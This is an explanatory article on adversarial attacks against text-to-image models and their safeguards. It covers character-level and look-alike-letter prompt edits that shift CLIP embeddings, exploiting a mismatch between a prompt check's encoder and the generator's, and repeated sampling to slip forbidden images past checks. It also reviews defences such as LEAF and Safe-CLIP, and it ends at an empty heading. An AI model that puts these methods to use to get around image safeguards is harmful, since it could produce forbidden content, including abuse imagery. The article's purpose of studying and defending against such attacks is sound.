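# Adversarial attacks on text-to-image models and the case for joint language and vision research on safeguards

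## How a text-to-image system works and where safeguards sit

A text-to-image system takes a written description, the prompt, and produces a picture to match it. Many are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the prompt. Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that anyone can download, gained more than 10 million users within two months of its release (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2024). Companies have since built image generation into general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Operators forbid some pictures and use safeguards to block requests for them, but some prompts get past the safeguards. Other prompts meet no safeguard because the request is innocent, yet the system still draws something the user did not ask for.

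The gravest misuse is making child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK-based organisation that traces such material and has it removed, counted 4,586 AI-generated still images of realistic abuse in 2025, about 1% of all the abuse images it recorded that year, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. A further 3,443 videos bring the year's total to 8,029 in IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* puts the total for 2024 and 2025 together at 15,036 images and videos, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024. Nearly all of those were stills, so the number of still images fell in 2025. It then rose again. In October 2026 IWF announced that it had found more AI-generated images in the first six months of 2026 than in the whole of 2025, and bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images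 in first half of 2026* (2026) gives the half-year figure as 6,310. Press figures for 2025 differ, partly because The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts 491 reports, each of which can contain many images. BRF's *Immer mehr KI-Bilder von Kindesmissbrauch im Netz* gives 4,512 still images, slightly fewer than IWF's own annual data. These counts don't measure attacks on safeguards, since IWF also describes models that offenders have trained on abuse imagery, and anyone who has such a model has no safeguard to bypass.

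### From prompt to embedding

Zhang and colleagues surveyed papers from before June 2024 and found that most attacks and defences used Stable Diffusion as their test case, because researchers can inspect its internals. They divide the model into three modules. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. A denoising network uses those numbers to shape a picture out of noise, and an image autoencoder translates between pixels and the compressed form in which the denoising network works.

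Suppose a user types "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door". A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. Common words get one token each, so this prompt yields eight. The tokenizer splits a rare or misspelt word into several fragments. The software then adds a start marker and an end marker and pads the sequence to a fixed length, which was 77 tokens in the first versions of Stable Diffusion. In the standard set-up, anything beyond that length never reaches the generator.

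The text encoder then gives each token a list of numbers, 768 of them in those versions, and passes the lists through a stack of layers in which each token takes in information from the tokens before it. By the last layer, the numbers for "bicycle" also carry some information about "red". These final numbers are the prompt's embedding, usually written *c*. The rest of the system receives the user's request only as this embedding, so two prompts with nearly the same embedding are nearly equivalent to the generator, even if their wording is very different.

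### How CLIP ties words to pictures

The first versions of Stable Diffusion used the pretrained text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on about 400 million captioned images from the internet and released in 2021. CLIP has one network for text and one for images, and each converts its input into a single embedding of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that an image and its caption get similar embeddings.

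Each training step takes a batch of N images with their N captions and computes the similarity sᵢⱼ between every image *i* and every caption *j*. The measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings: it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Of the N × N similarities, only the N that join an image to its own caption should be high. For image *i* the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

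ℓᵢ = −log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) )

Here sᵢᵢ is the similarity between the image and its own caption, the sum Σⱼ runs over all the captions in the batch, and τ is a small positive number that sharpens the contrast between high and low similarities. The loss is close to zero when the right caption scores far above the rest, and it grows as the wrong captions' scores get closer to the right one's. CLIP's training also calculates this loss for each caption against all the images in the batch, and averages the two. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so a photograph of a red bicycle was compared with its own caption and 32,767 others.

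Closeness in CLIP therefore reflects which words and pictures appear together on the internet, not whether a sentence is grammatical or a picture is permitted. Stable Diffusion's developers kept CLIP's text encoder fixed while training the rest of the system, so the generator inherited whatever the encoder had learned, including its mistakes.

### Removing the noise

The denoising network works on a latent representation of the picture, a much smaller grid of numbers, rather than on pixels. The encoder half of the autoencoder compresses a picture into this grid, and the decoder half turns a grid back into a picture. In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, which takes 786,432 numbers to store, became a latent grid of 16,384 numbers. Because it removes noise from the latent representation, Stable Diffusion is called a latent diffusion model. Zhang and colleagues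 contrast it with models such as Google's Imagen, which remove noise directly from pixels.

To train the network, the developers take the latent grid z₀ of a real picture and mix it with noise:

zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The symbol ε stands for a grid of random numbers from a normal distribution, *t* for the step, from 1 to some maximum T, and ᾱₜ for a preset number that falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. An early zₜ is thus a slightly grainy version of the picture, and the last is practically pure noise. The network receives the noisy grid zₜ, the step *t* and the caption's embedding *c*, and has to estimate the noise. Call its estimate ε̂(zₜ, c, t). The denoising loss is

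L = E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, c, t)‖²

where the double bars with the square stand for the sum of the squared differences between the true noise and the estimate, and E for the average over training pictures, random noise and steps. When little of the picture is left in zₜ, the caption is the best clue to what lies under the noise, and that is why the network learns to use it. The loss has no term for what a picture may show. If the training pictures include violence, the same procedure that teaches the network bicycles teaches it violence as well.

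Generation reverses this process, starting with a grid of pure noise. The network estimates the noise in the grid, and the software subtracts part of that estimate and feeds the slightly cleaner grid back to the network. After a few dozen rounds, the decoder turns the finished latent grid into pixels. Roughly speaking, the early rounds set the layout, such as a tall rectangle with something two-wheeled in front of it, and the later rounds fill in details such as the spokes and the paint.

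The words enter through cross-attention, a kind of layer that occurs at many points in the denoising network:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Each position in the grid supplies a query, a row of the table Q. Each token of the prompt supplies a key and a value, rows of K and V, which the layer computes from *c*. The product QKᵀ scores how well each position matches each token. The length of a query, *d*, is used to keep the scores in a workable range, and softmax turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each position then receives a blend of the tokens' values in those proportions. In the positions where the door is forming, "door" and "blue" should have the largest weights. Sometimes they do not, and the picture shows a blue bicycle leaning against a red door. Zhang and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion has trouble drawing several objects from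 one prompt and giving each object its own properties. The basic system never compares the finished picture with the prompt, so it cannot detect these errors.

Left to itself, a network with this training follows the prompt only loosely. Classifier-free guidance makes it follow more closely. In each round the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt's embedding and once with the embedding of an empty prompt, ∅, and the software exaggerates the difference:

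ε̃ = ε̂(zₜ, ∅, t) + w · ( ε̂(zₜ, c, t) − ε̂(zₜ, ∅, t) )

The left-hand side, ε̃, is the estimate the system uses, and *w* is the guidance scale. At w = 0 the prompt has no influence, and at w = 1 the formula gives the ordinary estimate with the prompt. In practice *w* is larger than 1, and a common setting for Stable Diffusion is 7.5. Suppose the estimate for one number in the grid is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. Guidance at 7.5 multiplies the difference of 0.10 to get 0.75, then adds that to 0.20 to get 0.95. Guidance magnifies whatever the embedding contributes, including both the bicycle and anything the user did not mean to put there.

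### When a language model rewrites the request

Newer products put a language model between the user and the generator. ChatGPT Images 2.0, which OpenAI introduced in April 2026, has a thinking mode in which a model reasons about the request, searches the web, uses other tools and can produce several images from one prompt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), which reports the product's tests and safeguards, describes the purpose as turning a basic prompt into a well-researched final image. Someone who asks for the bicycle and the door may get a particular make of bicycle in a particular street because the language model added those details. OpenAI does not disclose in the card what kind of generator draws the image, so it is unclear whether the formulas for Stable Diffusion describe it.

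When a language model rewrites the user's prompt, the image model may follow instructions the user didn't write. A safeguard that checks only the original prompt can miss content added during rewriting, for instance from a web page. One that checks only the rewritten prompt depends on the language model having kept the user's meaning. Users can also upload images to edit, so a request may combine text and an image.

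The operator can also use the rewriting step as a safeguard. OpenAI trained the thinking mode to turn adversarial requests into safe ones, and in the company's tests this mode produced forbidden images less often than the standard mode, even before any checks were applied. Outsiders have only results based on OpenAI's own prompts and grading, but the mechanism is plausible because a language model that works out the purpose of a request has more information for judging it than an encoder that converts the request directly into numbers.

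### Three places for a safeguard

A prompt check screens the request before the system generates an image, so a refusal at this point saves all the computation for denoising. But because no image exists yet, the check has to predict from the words what the generator will draw, which depends on how the generator behaves as well as on what the text means.

An in-model safeguard changes the generator's weights (the numbers set during training) or the way it samples an image, to keep it from producing certain content. In concept erasure, for example, developers edit a trained model so that it no longer depicts a chosen concept. Changing the weights is useful for downloadable models because the change comes with the download, whereas a prompt check is a separate program that someone running the model on a private computer can leave out.

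An image check inspects the finished picture before the user sees it. It does not rely on the wording of the prompt, so clever phrasing alone does not get around it. But the pixels alone may not reveal that a face belongs to a real person who never agreed to the picture. ChatGPT Images 2.0 checks the request, uploaded pictures and the result.

Zhang and colleagues classify defences differently. Their external safeguards detect or correct a malicious prompt before it reaches the model, and their internal safeguards modify the model's parameters and features. Rewriting a request into a safe one is an external safeguard. The image check fits neither category, which is odd because their own description of an attack on safeguards assumes a system that also filters images.

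### Adversarial prompts and what the attacker knows

An adversarial prompt is worded to make a system produce an image that its safeguards should stop, or one that departs from the prompt's plain meaning. Zhang and colleagues distinguish targeted from untargeted attacks. In a targeted attack, the adversary wants particular forbidden content and assumes that safeguards stand in the way. In an untargeted attack, the adversary slightly alters an ordinary prompt and succeeds if the picture no longer shows what the original prompt would have produced. For example, if a prompt asks for a bicycle and a blue door, and a few stray characters after "a blue door" make the bicycle vanish, the attack has worked even though nobody would object to the picture. Untargeted attacks test the system's robustness, while targeted attacks test its safety. The altered prompt need not look strange, and some of the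 untargeted attacks in the survey use grammatical sentences with several objects and attributes, which Stable Diffusion handles poorly.

The size of the alteration affects which defences work. An adversary can change characters within a word, swap, add or delete whole words, or rewrite the sentence. A spelling corrector may undo character changes but does not help against a rewritten sentence. Zhang and colleagues consider most attacks of the period easy to detect because they add conspicuous noise to the prompt or rewrite it wholesale. They also find that the defences of the time worked tolerably well on prompts that contained an explicit word for the forbidden content and less well on adversarial prompts that avoided one.

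An implicitly adversarial prompt looks harmless but leads to a harmful image, whether or not the user intended harm. A safeguard that looks for odd spellings, gibberish or forbidden words will find nothing in it. This is the harder case for a prompt check because the harm comes from what the generator does with the words.

Attackers also differ in how much they know. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can calculate how a small change to the prompt would affect the result. A black-box attacker sees only the system's outputs, for example through a company's programming interface, and has to infer the rest by trial and error. Anyone who downloads Stable Diffusion has white-box access to it, while outsiders who test ChatGPT have black-box access. Some systems fall between the two, since a closed product may contain a public component that an attacker who suspects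 its presence can study directly. White-box access also helps operators with red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail, because they can look inside their own models when outsiders cannot.

### The failure condition

Let C(p) = 1 mean that the prompt check passes prompt *p*, and let y = G(p, r) be the image that the generator G makes from *p* and the random starting noise *r*. Let F be the set of images that the operator forbids, and let D(y) = 1 mean that the image check passes image *y*. The system fails on *p* and *r* when

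C(p) = 1 and G(p, r) ∈ F and D(G(p, r)) = 1

In words, the prompt check passes the prompt, the generator produces forbidden content, and the image check passes the image. An in-model safeguard has no term of its own because it acts by changing G. If a language model rewrites the request, G(p, r) becomes G(R(p), r).

The condition does not include intent, so it covers both adversarial and implicitly adversarial prompts. It does not cover most untargeted attacks. For example, a picture with the bicycle missing is not in F, and there is no reason for a safeguard to block it.

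Because *r* changes from one attempt to the next, the same prompt may get a forbidden image through on one attempt and not on another, and a user can keep trying. If a prompt succeeds in 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts is about 64%, assuming the attempts are independent and the operator does not step in.

All three parts of the condition must hold at once, which is the reason for having more than one safeguard. How much a second safeguard adds depends on whether it misses the same cases as the first. Suppose the prompt check and the image check would each miss one in ten of the requests that lead to forbidden images. One such request in a hundred gets past both if their mistakes are unrelated, but one in ten does if they miss the same requests, in which case the second check adds no protection.

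The set F is also less definite than the notation suggests. An operator writes its rules in ordinary language, and any test needs a classifier, a model or a person to judge whether an image breaks them. Two judges can produce different failure rates for the same images. The condition also leaves out the opposite error, over-refusal, which is the blocking of requests that the operator's rules allow, such as those for the red bicycle and the blue door. A system that refused every prompt would never fail by this definition but would be useless, so any account of a safeguard has to include its over-refusal.

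## How prompts exploit the text encoder

Someone who reads "a red bicylce leaning against a blue door" will probably correct the misspelling without noticing it. A text encoder has no separate step for corrections, so it converts the misspelled text into an embedding, which the generator uses to make the image. An attacker who targets the encoder therefore looks for changes to the prompt that a person would barely notice but that shift the embedding a lot.

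### From spelling to embedding

The problem starts with the tokenizer, which splits the prompt into tokens. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (Gu, 2024) explains that developers can split text into words, subwords or characters. CLIP's developers chose subwords, so "bicylce" might become "bi", "cyl" and "ce". None of these tokens is linked to the entry for "bicycle", and "cyl" also begins "cylinder". *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how a small spelling change leaves the encoder with several unrelated tokens in place of the original one. The encoder's later layers can repair some of the damage because they combine each token with the ones before it. Common misspellings also appear in the training captions, so the encoder handles them better than rare ones.

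The tokenizer's vocabulary includes single characters, so it can split any string into tokens. The encoder gives a meaningless string an embedding just as it does a sentence, and it has no output that stands for "not a word".

CLIP's training captions add a further difficulty because they come from the internet and include file names, product codes, hashtags and scraps of other languages. If a product code often appeared beside photographs of one kind of camera, training would have moved the code's embedding towards cameras, and a person reading the code in a prompt would have no way of knowing this. The training loss also puts little pressure on CLIP to learn word order. CLIP can usually match the photograph of the red bicycle with its caption by detecting "red", "bicycle", "blue" and "door", because a caption with the colours swapped is unlikely to be in the same batch. *Asymmetric Bias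 in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (Shahgir, Kong and colleagues, 2023) describes CLIP as close to a bag of words, meaning that it registers which words occur but little of how they relate.

Very different texts can therefore have similar embeddings. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) took 100 photo captions and searched for other texts whose embeddings matched each caption's as closely as possible. With the CLIP encoder that Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses, the texts they found had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to the originals but contained only 34% of the captions' words. With a larger CLIP model, the similarity was 0.94 and the share of words was 44%. These figures compare one summary vector per text, whereas Stable Diffusion's generator receives a vector for every token, so two texts with nearly the same summary vector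 can still produce different pictures.

### Pushing the embedding away

For an untargeted attack, which only has to make the picture depart from the prompt, the survey by Zhang and colleagues gives this objective:

min over p′ of cos( E(p′), E(p) ), where cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here *p* is the clean prompt, *p′* the altered one and E the text encoder. The attacker has to limit how much *p′* may differ from *p*, since otherwise the solution would be a prompt about something else. Comparing the pictures would be more direct, and Zhang and colleagues describe a method that does so with an image classifier, but calculating how each change to the prompt affects the picture takes a lot of computation. Comparing embeddings requires only the text encoder, which is public for Stable Diffusion.

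A hypothetical encoder gives each text just two numbers. The first rises with how strongly the text calls for a bicycle, and the second rises with how strongly it calls for a door.

| Text | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "a bicycle by a door" (the clean prompt) | (4, 3) | 1 |
| "a two-wheeler next to a doorway" | (8, 6) | 1 |
| the clean prompt with a common misspelling of "bicycle" | (3, 4) | 0.96 |
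| the clean prompt with a rare misspelling of "bicycle" | (0, 5) | 0.60 |

The cosine similarity to the clean prompt is (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 24/25 for the common misspelling and (4×0 + 3×5) / (5×5) = 15/25 for the rare one. The rewording shares hardly any words with the clean prompt, but its embedding points in exactly the same direction, so its similarity is 1 regardless of length. An attacker who follows the objective picks the rare misspelling, which has the lowest similarity, and the resulting picture shows a door with no bicycle. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers without such clear labels, but the calculation is the same.

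Suppose there are ten possible misspellings, nine of which land on (3, 4) and one on (0, 5). Someone who mistypes at random gets an average similarity of 0.92 and nearly always a bicycle. An attacker who tries all ten can find the one that gives 0.60 every time. *ProTIP* (2024), which presents a method for verifying the robustness of text-to-image models, distinguishes between probabilistic robustness, which concerns random errors, and deterministic robustness, which concerns the worst case. A model can do well on the first and badly on the second, so to interpret a claim that it is "sensitive to typos", one needs to know whether the typos were random or chosen by an attacker.

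### Five characters and everyday typos

In an early experiment, *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (Zhuang, Zhang and Liu, 2023) tested attacks on version 1.4 of the model, assuming an attacker who has the CLIP text encoder but never runs the image generator. The researchers added a five-character "word" to the end of each of 20 simple scene descriptions written by ChatGPT and generated ten images per prompt. They then used CLIP to calculate the cosine similarity between each picture and the original description, known as the CLIP score. The score averaged 0.277 for the clean prompts, 0.271 with five random characters and 0.203 with the most effective of their three methods for choosing the characters. By this measure, random characters had almost no effect, although the paper states that five of them can significantly alter the picture.

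Zhuang and colleagues could also target one object and leave the rest of the scene largely unchanged. The score between the picture and the name of the unwanted object fell from 0.229 to 0.186. In another case, adding five characters to a prompt for a black bicycle against a brick wall produced pictures of robots. They suspected an accidental pun, since an added "E" after "wall" suggests the robot film *WALL-E*. Yet when they added just the letter, or spelled out the film's title, the score stayed between 0.285 and 0.297, close to the clean prompt's 0.293, whereas the five characters had lowered it to 0.217. A reader couldn't have worked out from the spelling how those characters affected the embedding. The experiment was small, though, and the scores came from CLIP, the same kind of model as the one under attack.

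Gao and colleagues limited their attacks to errors that people actually make, namely typos, look-alike letters (an accented "e" for a plain one) and spellings that sound alike. Their attacker could see only the pictures. The main test used Stable Diffusion and 100 prompts from each of four collections, with an average length of about ten words. With the more aggressive of their two attack objectives, the average attack needed between two and three single-character edits for typos, about two for look-alike letters and between five and six for sound-alikes. The clean prompts had CLIP scores of 25 to 29, and these edits lowered the scores by 4.4 to 6.5 points. Three human raters judged that the picture matched the original text clearly worse in 76% to 86% of cases. With the other objective, which made fewer edits, the range was 70% to 84%, so the paper's statement that the human score never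 fell below 75% holds only for the more aggressive objective. For OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the paper gives example pictures but no success rates.

Look-alike letters did the most damage as the share of altered words grew, at least on ordinary image captions. Gao and colleagues suggest that such a letter completely destroys the original word's embedding. This fits how the tokenizer works, because an accented letter is a different character, however similar it looks.

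Some images counted as model failures may accurately depict the edited prompt. Abad Rocamora and colleagues show that changing a single letter can turn "bear" into "beer", after which the model correctly draws beer. They exclude edits that create a new English word. Gao and colleagues intended their edits to preserve meaning, but one of their illustrations changes a "red" ball to a "read" one, so this may explain some of their successes.

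Gao and colleagues also doubt that the encoder is solely responsible. They compared attacks on the encoder alone with attacks on the diffusion process, which were designed to spoil the image while barely changing the text embedding. For typos in the ChatGPT prompts, each one-point drop in similarity between the texts came with a drop in the match between text and image of 0.46 points for the diffusion attacks and 0.21 points for the encoder attacks, so even a perfectly stable encoder would have solved only part of the problem.

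Small edits to a prompt can affect safety even when they aren't meant to produce forbidden content. Abad Rocamora and colleagues edited ordinary photo captions only to move their embeddings away from the originals, then generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ran them through a filter for sexual and other unsafe content. The filter flagged 0.64% of images from the unedited captions, 2.16% after two character edits and 2.70% after four. Some of these may be false alarms, since distorted images can also confuse a filter. But it is at least plausible that moving an embedding away from its original position sometimes puts it near unsafe content.

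### Some swaps are much easier than their reverse

An attack's chance of success also depends on what the attacker wants the model to draw in place of the original subject. Shahgir and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They wrote 100 pairs of harmless sentences that differ in a single noun, such as a swan and a horse swimming in a lake, and added text to the original sentence to try to make the model draw the target noun instead. They made ten attempts per pair, generated five images per attempt, and counted an attempt as successful if most of its images matched the target. InstructBLIP, a vision-language model, judged the matches. It agreed with the majority of three human raters on 86% of 200 sample images.

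On average, 26% of attempts succeeded, but the rate varied widely with the pair of subjects and the direction of the swap. All ten attempts to turn the swan into a horse failed, while nine out of ten succeeded in the opposite direction. A human dancing in the rain became a robot in 60% of attempts, but a robot never became a human. Other pairs were more even. Swapping a man reading in a library for a woman worked 70% of the time, and the opposite swap worked 50% of the time. Swapping a dragon beside a treasure chest for a knight failed in both directions.

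Shahgir and colleagues tested whether the generator drifts towards the more natural scene, such as a swan rather than a horse swimming in a lake. They measured naturalness by perplexity, which is how unlikely a sentence is under a language model, and found practically no correlation with success (r = 0.05). A better predictor was what the model draws when the prompt leaves the object open. They Replaced the noun with a padding token and measured how far the original and target sentences each lay from this baseline. Attempts succeeded 40% of the time when the target was nearer to the baseline than the original was, and 12% of the time when it was farther away. (Their printed formula uses cosine similarities, which would reverse the sign, but the description in words and the listed cases fit distances.) The baseline can differ from what people expect. In an aquarium, for example, people would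 expect a fish, but Stable Diffusion's baseline was much closer to a turtle.

Attack success also depended on how reliably the generator could draw the target when asked plainly. When it did so at least 90% of the time and the target lay nearer the baseline, 60% of attempts succeeded; when neither condition held, 5% did. Those rates come from only 27 and 19 pairs, respectively. On 1,000 pairs made automatically from photo captions, the rates were 35% and 9%. These are probably the better guide, although some pairs in the larger set were faulty because both sentences described the same picture. The added text also tended to include the target's name or a synonym, so to some extent the experiment measures which of two named objects the generator is more likely to draw, not only how well an attacker can hide a meaning in strange text.

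Because of this asymmetry, an average attack success rate is a poor guide to the risk for a particular kind of content. A team testing a safeguard could try a dozen swaps, happen to choose the resistant directions, and conclude that the encoder is robust. Shahgir and colleagues leave open whether models other than Stable Diffusion have the same bias.

### When the check and the generator use different encoders

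A prompt check may have its own encoder, or may be a language model with a different tokenizer and different training data from the generator's encoder. The decision to pass a prompt depends on how the check encodes it, but the picture depends on how the generator encodes it. The check may therefore place a prompt among harmless texts when the generator's encoder does not. The two will mostly agree on ordinary sentences, because both were trained on plenty of them. They are more likely to disagree on misspellings, rare strings and odd mixtures of words, which are scarce in the training data of both and which an attacker is likely to try.

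Suppose an operator forbids pictures of bicycles. In the two-number example, the direction for "bicycle" is (1, 0). The check uses encoder A, which gives a garbled prompt the embedding (0, 5). The cosine similarity to the "bicycle" direction is 0, so the check allows the prompt. The generator uses encoder B, which gives the same prompt the embedding (4, 3). The similarity is now 0.8, and the generator draws a bicycle. The check and the generator both work as designed, but they use different embeddings of the prompt.

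An operator can remove this disagreement between the check and the generator by having the check classify the generator's own embedding, though the two may still disagree if the check uses the summary vector while the generator uses the vectors for every token. The check also inherits the encoder's mistakes, and if the encoder is public, an attacker with white-box access can study both at once. A separate encoder makes it less likely that both components err on the same prompt, but they will then interpret some prompts differently.

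Some evidence suggests that an encoder can be fragile when used as a filter. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that developers use CLIP to filter datasets and detect unsafe content, so a missed match can do harm. As a stand-in for a filter, they tested image search with 1,000 ordinary captions. The standard encoder ranked the right photograph first for 49% of them. After two character edits, chosen to move the caption towards an unrelated text, that fell to 31%. This shows how much small edits can degrade one encoder's matching, but it is harder to establish how often two encoders in a commercial product disagree, because an outsider would first need to know which ones the company uses.

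### Retraining the encoder

The most direct reply is to train the encoder so that small edits no longer move the embedding. Abad Rocamora and colleagues do this with a method called LEAF, whose objective is

min over θ of Σᵢ max over p′ᵢ of ‖ E₀(pᵢ) − E_θ(p′ᵢ) ‖²

E₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and E_θ is the copy being trained, with weights θ. The inner maximum selects the altered text p′ᵢ, within a set number of character edits of pᵢ, whose embedding is farthest from the original one. The outer minimum adjusts the weights to move that embedding closer to the original. In the two-number example, the common misspelling is at a squared distance of 2 from (4, 3) and the rare one is at 16 + 4 = 20, so training uses the rare one. Because the target is always the original encoder's embedding of the clean text, the new encoder can be used in an existing generator without retraining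 the rest of the system.

The improvement is only partial. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two character edits to ordinary captions reduced the similarity between the clean and altered embeddings to 0.33 with the original encoder and 0.73 with LEAF. The CLIP score between caption and picture fell from about 31 out of 100 for clean captions to 23.0 with the original encoder and 25.2 with LEAF, so LEAF recovered only about a quarter of the loss. With the newer SDXL model, which has two CLIP encoders, LEAF raised the score from 24.7 to 27.1, compared with about 32 for clean captions. LEAF doesn't cover changes of whole words, because these often alter the meaning and leave no correct embedding to restore. Putting a spelling corrector in front of the encoder is not an easy substitute, since earlier work by Abad Rocamora showed that attackers can readily defeat such correctors.

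Training an encoder to ignore small spelling changes can also make it miss changes in meaning, because a single letter can turn one word into another. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed edits that create new words, the encoder in effect learned to treat "bear" and "beer" as the same. It resisted attacks better, but its accuracy at recognising objects in photographs fell from 74.7% to 65.5%, and the embeddings of different object names moved closer together. With such edits excluded, accuracy was 72.6%.

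LEAF restores the meaning of a garbled prompt, which doesn't help if the operator forbids that meaning. *Safe-CLIP* (2023) addresses this case by fine-tuning CLIP on matched safe and unsafe sentences and images. A language model trained to convert safe sentences into unsafe ones and back writes the sentences, and a text-to-image generator makes the images. The fine-tuning is meant to stop CLIP from mapping unsafe words or images to unsafe regions of the embedding space. If bicycles were the forbidden content, "a bicycle by a door" would move from (4, 3) to near (0, 3), and the generator would draw the door. AdvUnlearn, a concept erasure method, also retrains the text encoder.

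Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared two text encoders, Safe-CLIP and LEAF, in Stable Diffusion 1.5. After two edits to ordinary captions, the filter flagged 1.08% of pictures with Safe-CLIP and 0.62% with LEAF, although LEAF was not designed for safety. Safe-CLIP did slightly better after three edits, and LEAF did slightly better after four. Because the original prompts were harmless, the comparison covers accidental drift and does not measure how either encoder handles deliberate attempts to get forbidden pictures.

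Safety training can also reduce a text encoder's accuracy on ordinary tasks. Safe-CLIP was considerably worse than the other CLIP versions at sorting news headlines by topic, with or without attacks. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi et al., 2025) attributes such losses to methods that force each unsafe concept towards one predefined safe target, which disrupts the arrangement of meanings that the model has learned. It instead redirects each unsafe concept to its nearest safe alternative, so the embeddings move less. This recovered up to 8.0% in zero-shot accuracy (accuracy on tasks for which the model had no specific training) over earlier methods, while safety remained robust in the paper's tests. The diagnosis is convincing because a generator depends on the rest of the embedding space staying unchanged.

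These safeguards don't restrict a user who runs a downloaded model, because the text encoder is a separate component and anyone who has the original can put it back.

### Do the results carry over to larger encoders?

Larger CLIP models were no more robust to attack. In the main test, a single chosen character edit per text cut the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder from 74% to 45%, and that of two larger CLIP models from 71% to 38% and from 67% to 36%. LEAF raised accuracy under attack to 60%, 50% and 47%, respectively.

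Many newer generators use a language model as text encoder, alone or beside CLIP. Google's Imagen used T5, a model trained only on text, and Stable Diffusion 3 combines T5 with two CLIP encoders. T5 may behave differently from CLIP because it never learned from image captions. A product code would not have moved towards cameras in its embedding space, and the generator has to learn the connection between text and pictures by itself. Predicting missing text also requires more attention to word order than matching captions to images does. Shahgir and colleagues acknowledge that closed models with other architectures, including Imagen, may be immune to the asymmetry they found. But T5 also splits words into subwords and gives every string an embedding, so some sensitivity to spelling probably remains.

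LEAF's objective uses only an encoder's outputs, so developers could in principle apply it to T5 or a larger language model, though this would take more computing power. However, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained and tested only CLIP encoders, so their percentages are not estimates for other kinds of encoder. Nor are the 2023 results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In a product where a language model rewrites the request first, the model would most likely correct "bicylce" to "bicycle" before the request reached the generator. Tricks that rely on stray characters would often fail for the same reason.

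## How prompts exploit the image generator

A prompt leaves most of the picture undecided, even if the text encoder makes no mistakes. "A red bicycle leaning against a blue door" does not specify the street, the weather or whether anyone is standing nearby, so the generator has to supply these details. It also has to match each colour to the right object, and it starts from different random noise every time. Forbidden content can enter at any of these points, even if no word in the prompt refers to it.

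### Details the prompt leaves out

Training teaches the denoising network to produce pictures like those it has seen with similar captions, so it fills gaps with whatever usually appeared there. Suppose an operator forbids pictures of alcohol and a user asks for "a birthday party". The generator draws an adults' party 20% of the time, with wine on the table in half of those pictures, and otherwise draws a children's party without wine. In general, if *v* stands for one version of the scene that the prompt allows, the probability of a forbidden image is

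Pr(G(p, r) ∈ F) = Σᵥ Pr(v | p) · Pr(G(p, r) ∈ F | v, p)

where the sum runs over all the versions. For the party, that is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 10%. Asking for "a child's birthday party" would bring it down to zero. These proportions come from the generator's training pictures, so a prompt check can't read them off the words.

A prompt can also make an object appear in the picture by naming it as something to leave out. "A street with no bicycles" still contains a token for "bicycles", and every position in the latent grid can draw on that token's value. Captions normally describe what a picture shows, not what is missing from it. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2025), a survey of how generators handle logic, found that explicit negations are almost absent from training data.

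Users of open models often work around this with a negative prompt, a separate list of things to avoid. Its embedding replaces that of the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance. If the network's estimate for one number in the grid is 0.30 with the prompt and 0.40 with the negative prompt, guidance at 7.5 multiplies the difference of −0.10 to get −0.75. Adding that to 0.40 gives −0.35, which is past 0.30 in the direction away from 0.40, so the picture moves away from the listed items. But the user has to know in advance what to list.

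### Colours that attach to the wrong object

Attribute binding means giving each object the properties that the prompt assigns to it. In Stable Diffusion, it depends largely on the cross-attention weights. Suppose a prompt asks for a blue door and also contains the word "red". At a position where the door is forming, the scaled scores are 1.0 for "blue" and 0.5 for "red". Ignoring the other tokens, softmax gives "blue" a weight of e^1.0 / (e^1.0 + e^0.5) = 62% and "red" 38%, so the door may come out purple. With scores of 4 and 0, the weights are 98% and 2%.

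The weight for "red" never reaches exactly zero, however large the gap between the scores. Vatsa and colleagues argue that this kind of continuous attention is fundamentally unsuitable for discrete logic. The argument is more convincing for negation and counting, where a picture is either right or wrong, than for colour, where nobody would notice a 2% weight on the wrong colour.

*When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026), which is mainly about harm from text drawn inside images, notes that earlier work links binding failures to incomplete captions in web-scale training data. For example, the caption "my new bike" doesn't identify which object in the photo is red, so the network can't learn this from the caption.

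A binding error becomes a safety problem when the operator allows a property on one object but not on another. For example, a prompt may request a museum scene with a nude statue and several visitors in coats. If the generator draws a visitor nude instead of the statue, the picture breaks the operator's rules even though every part of the request was acceptable.

### How one object displaces another

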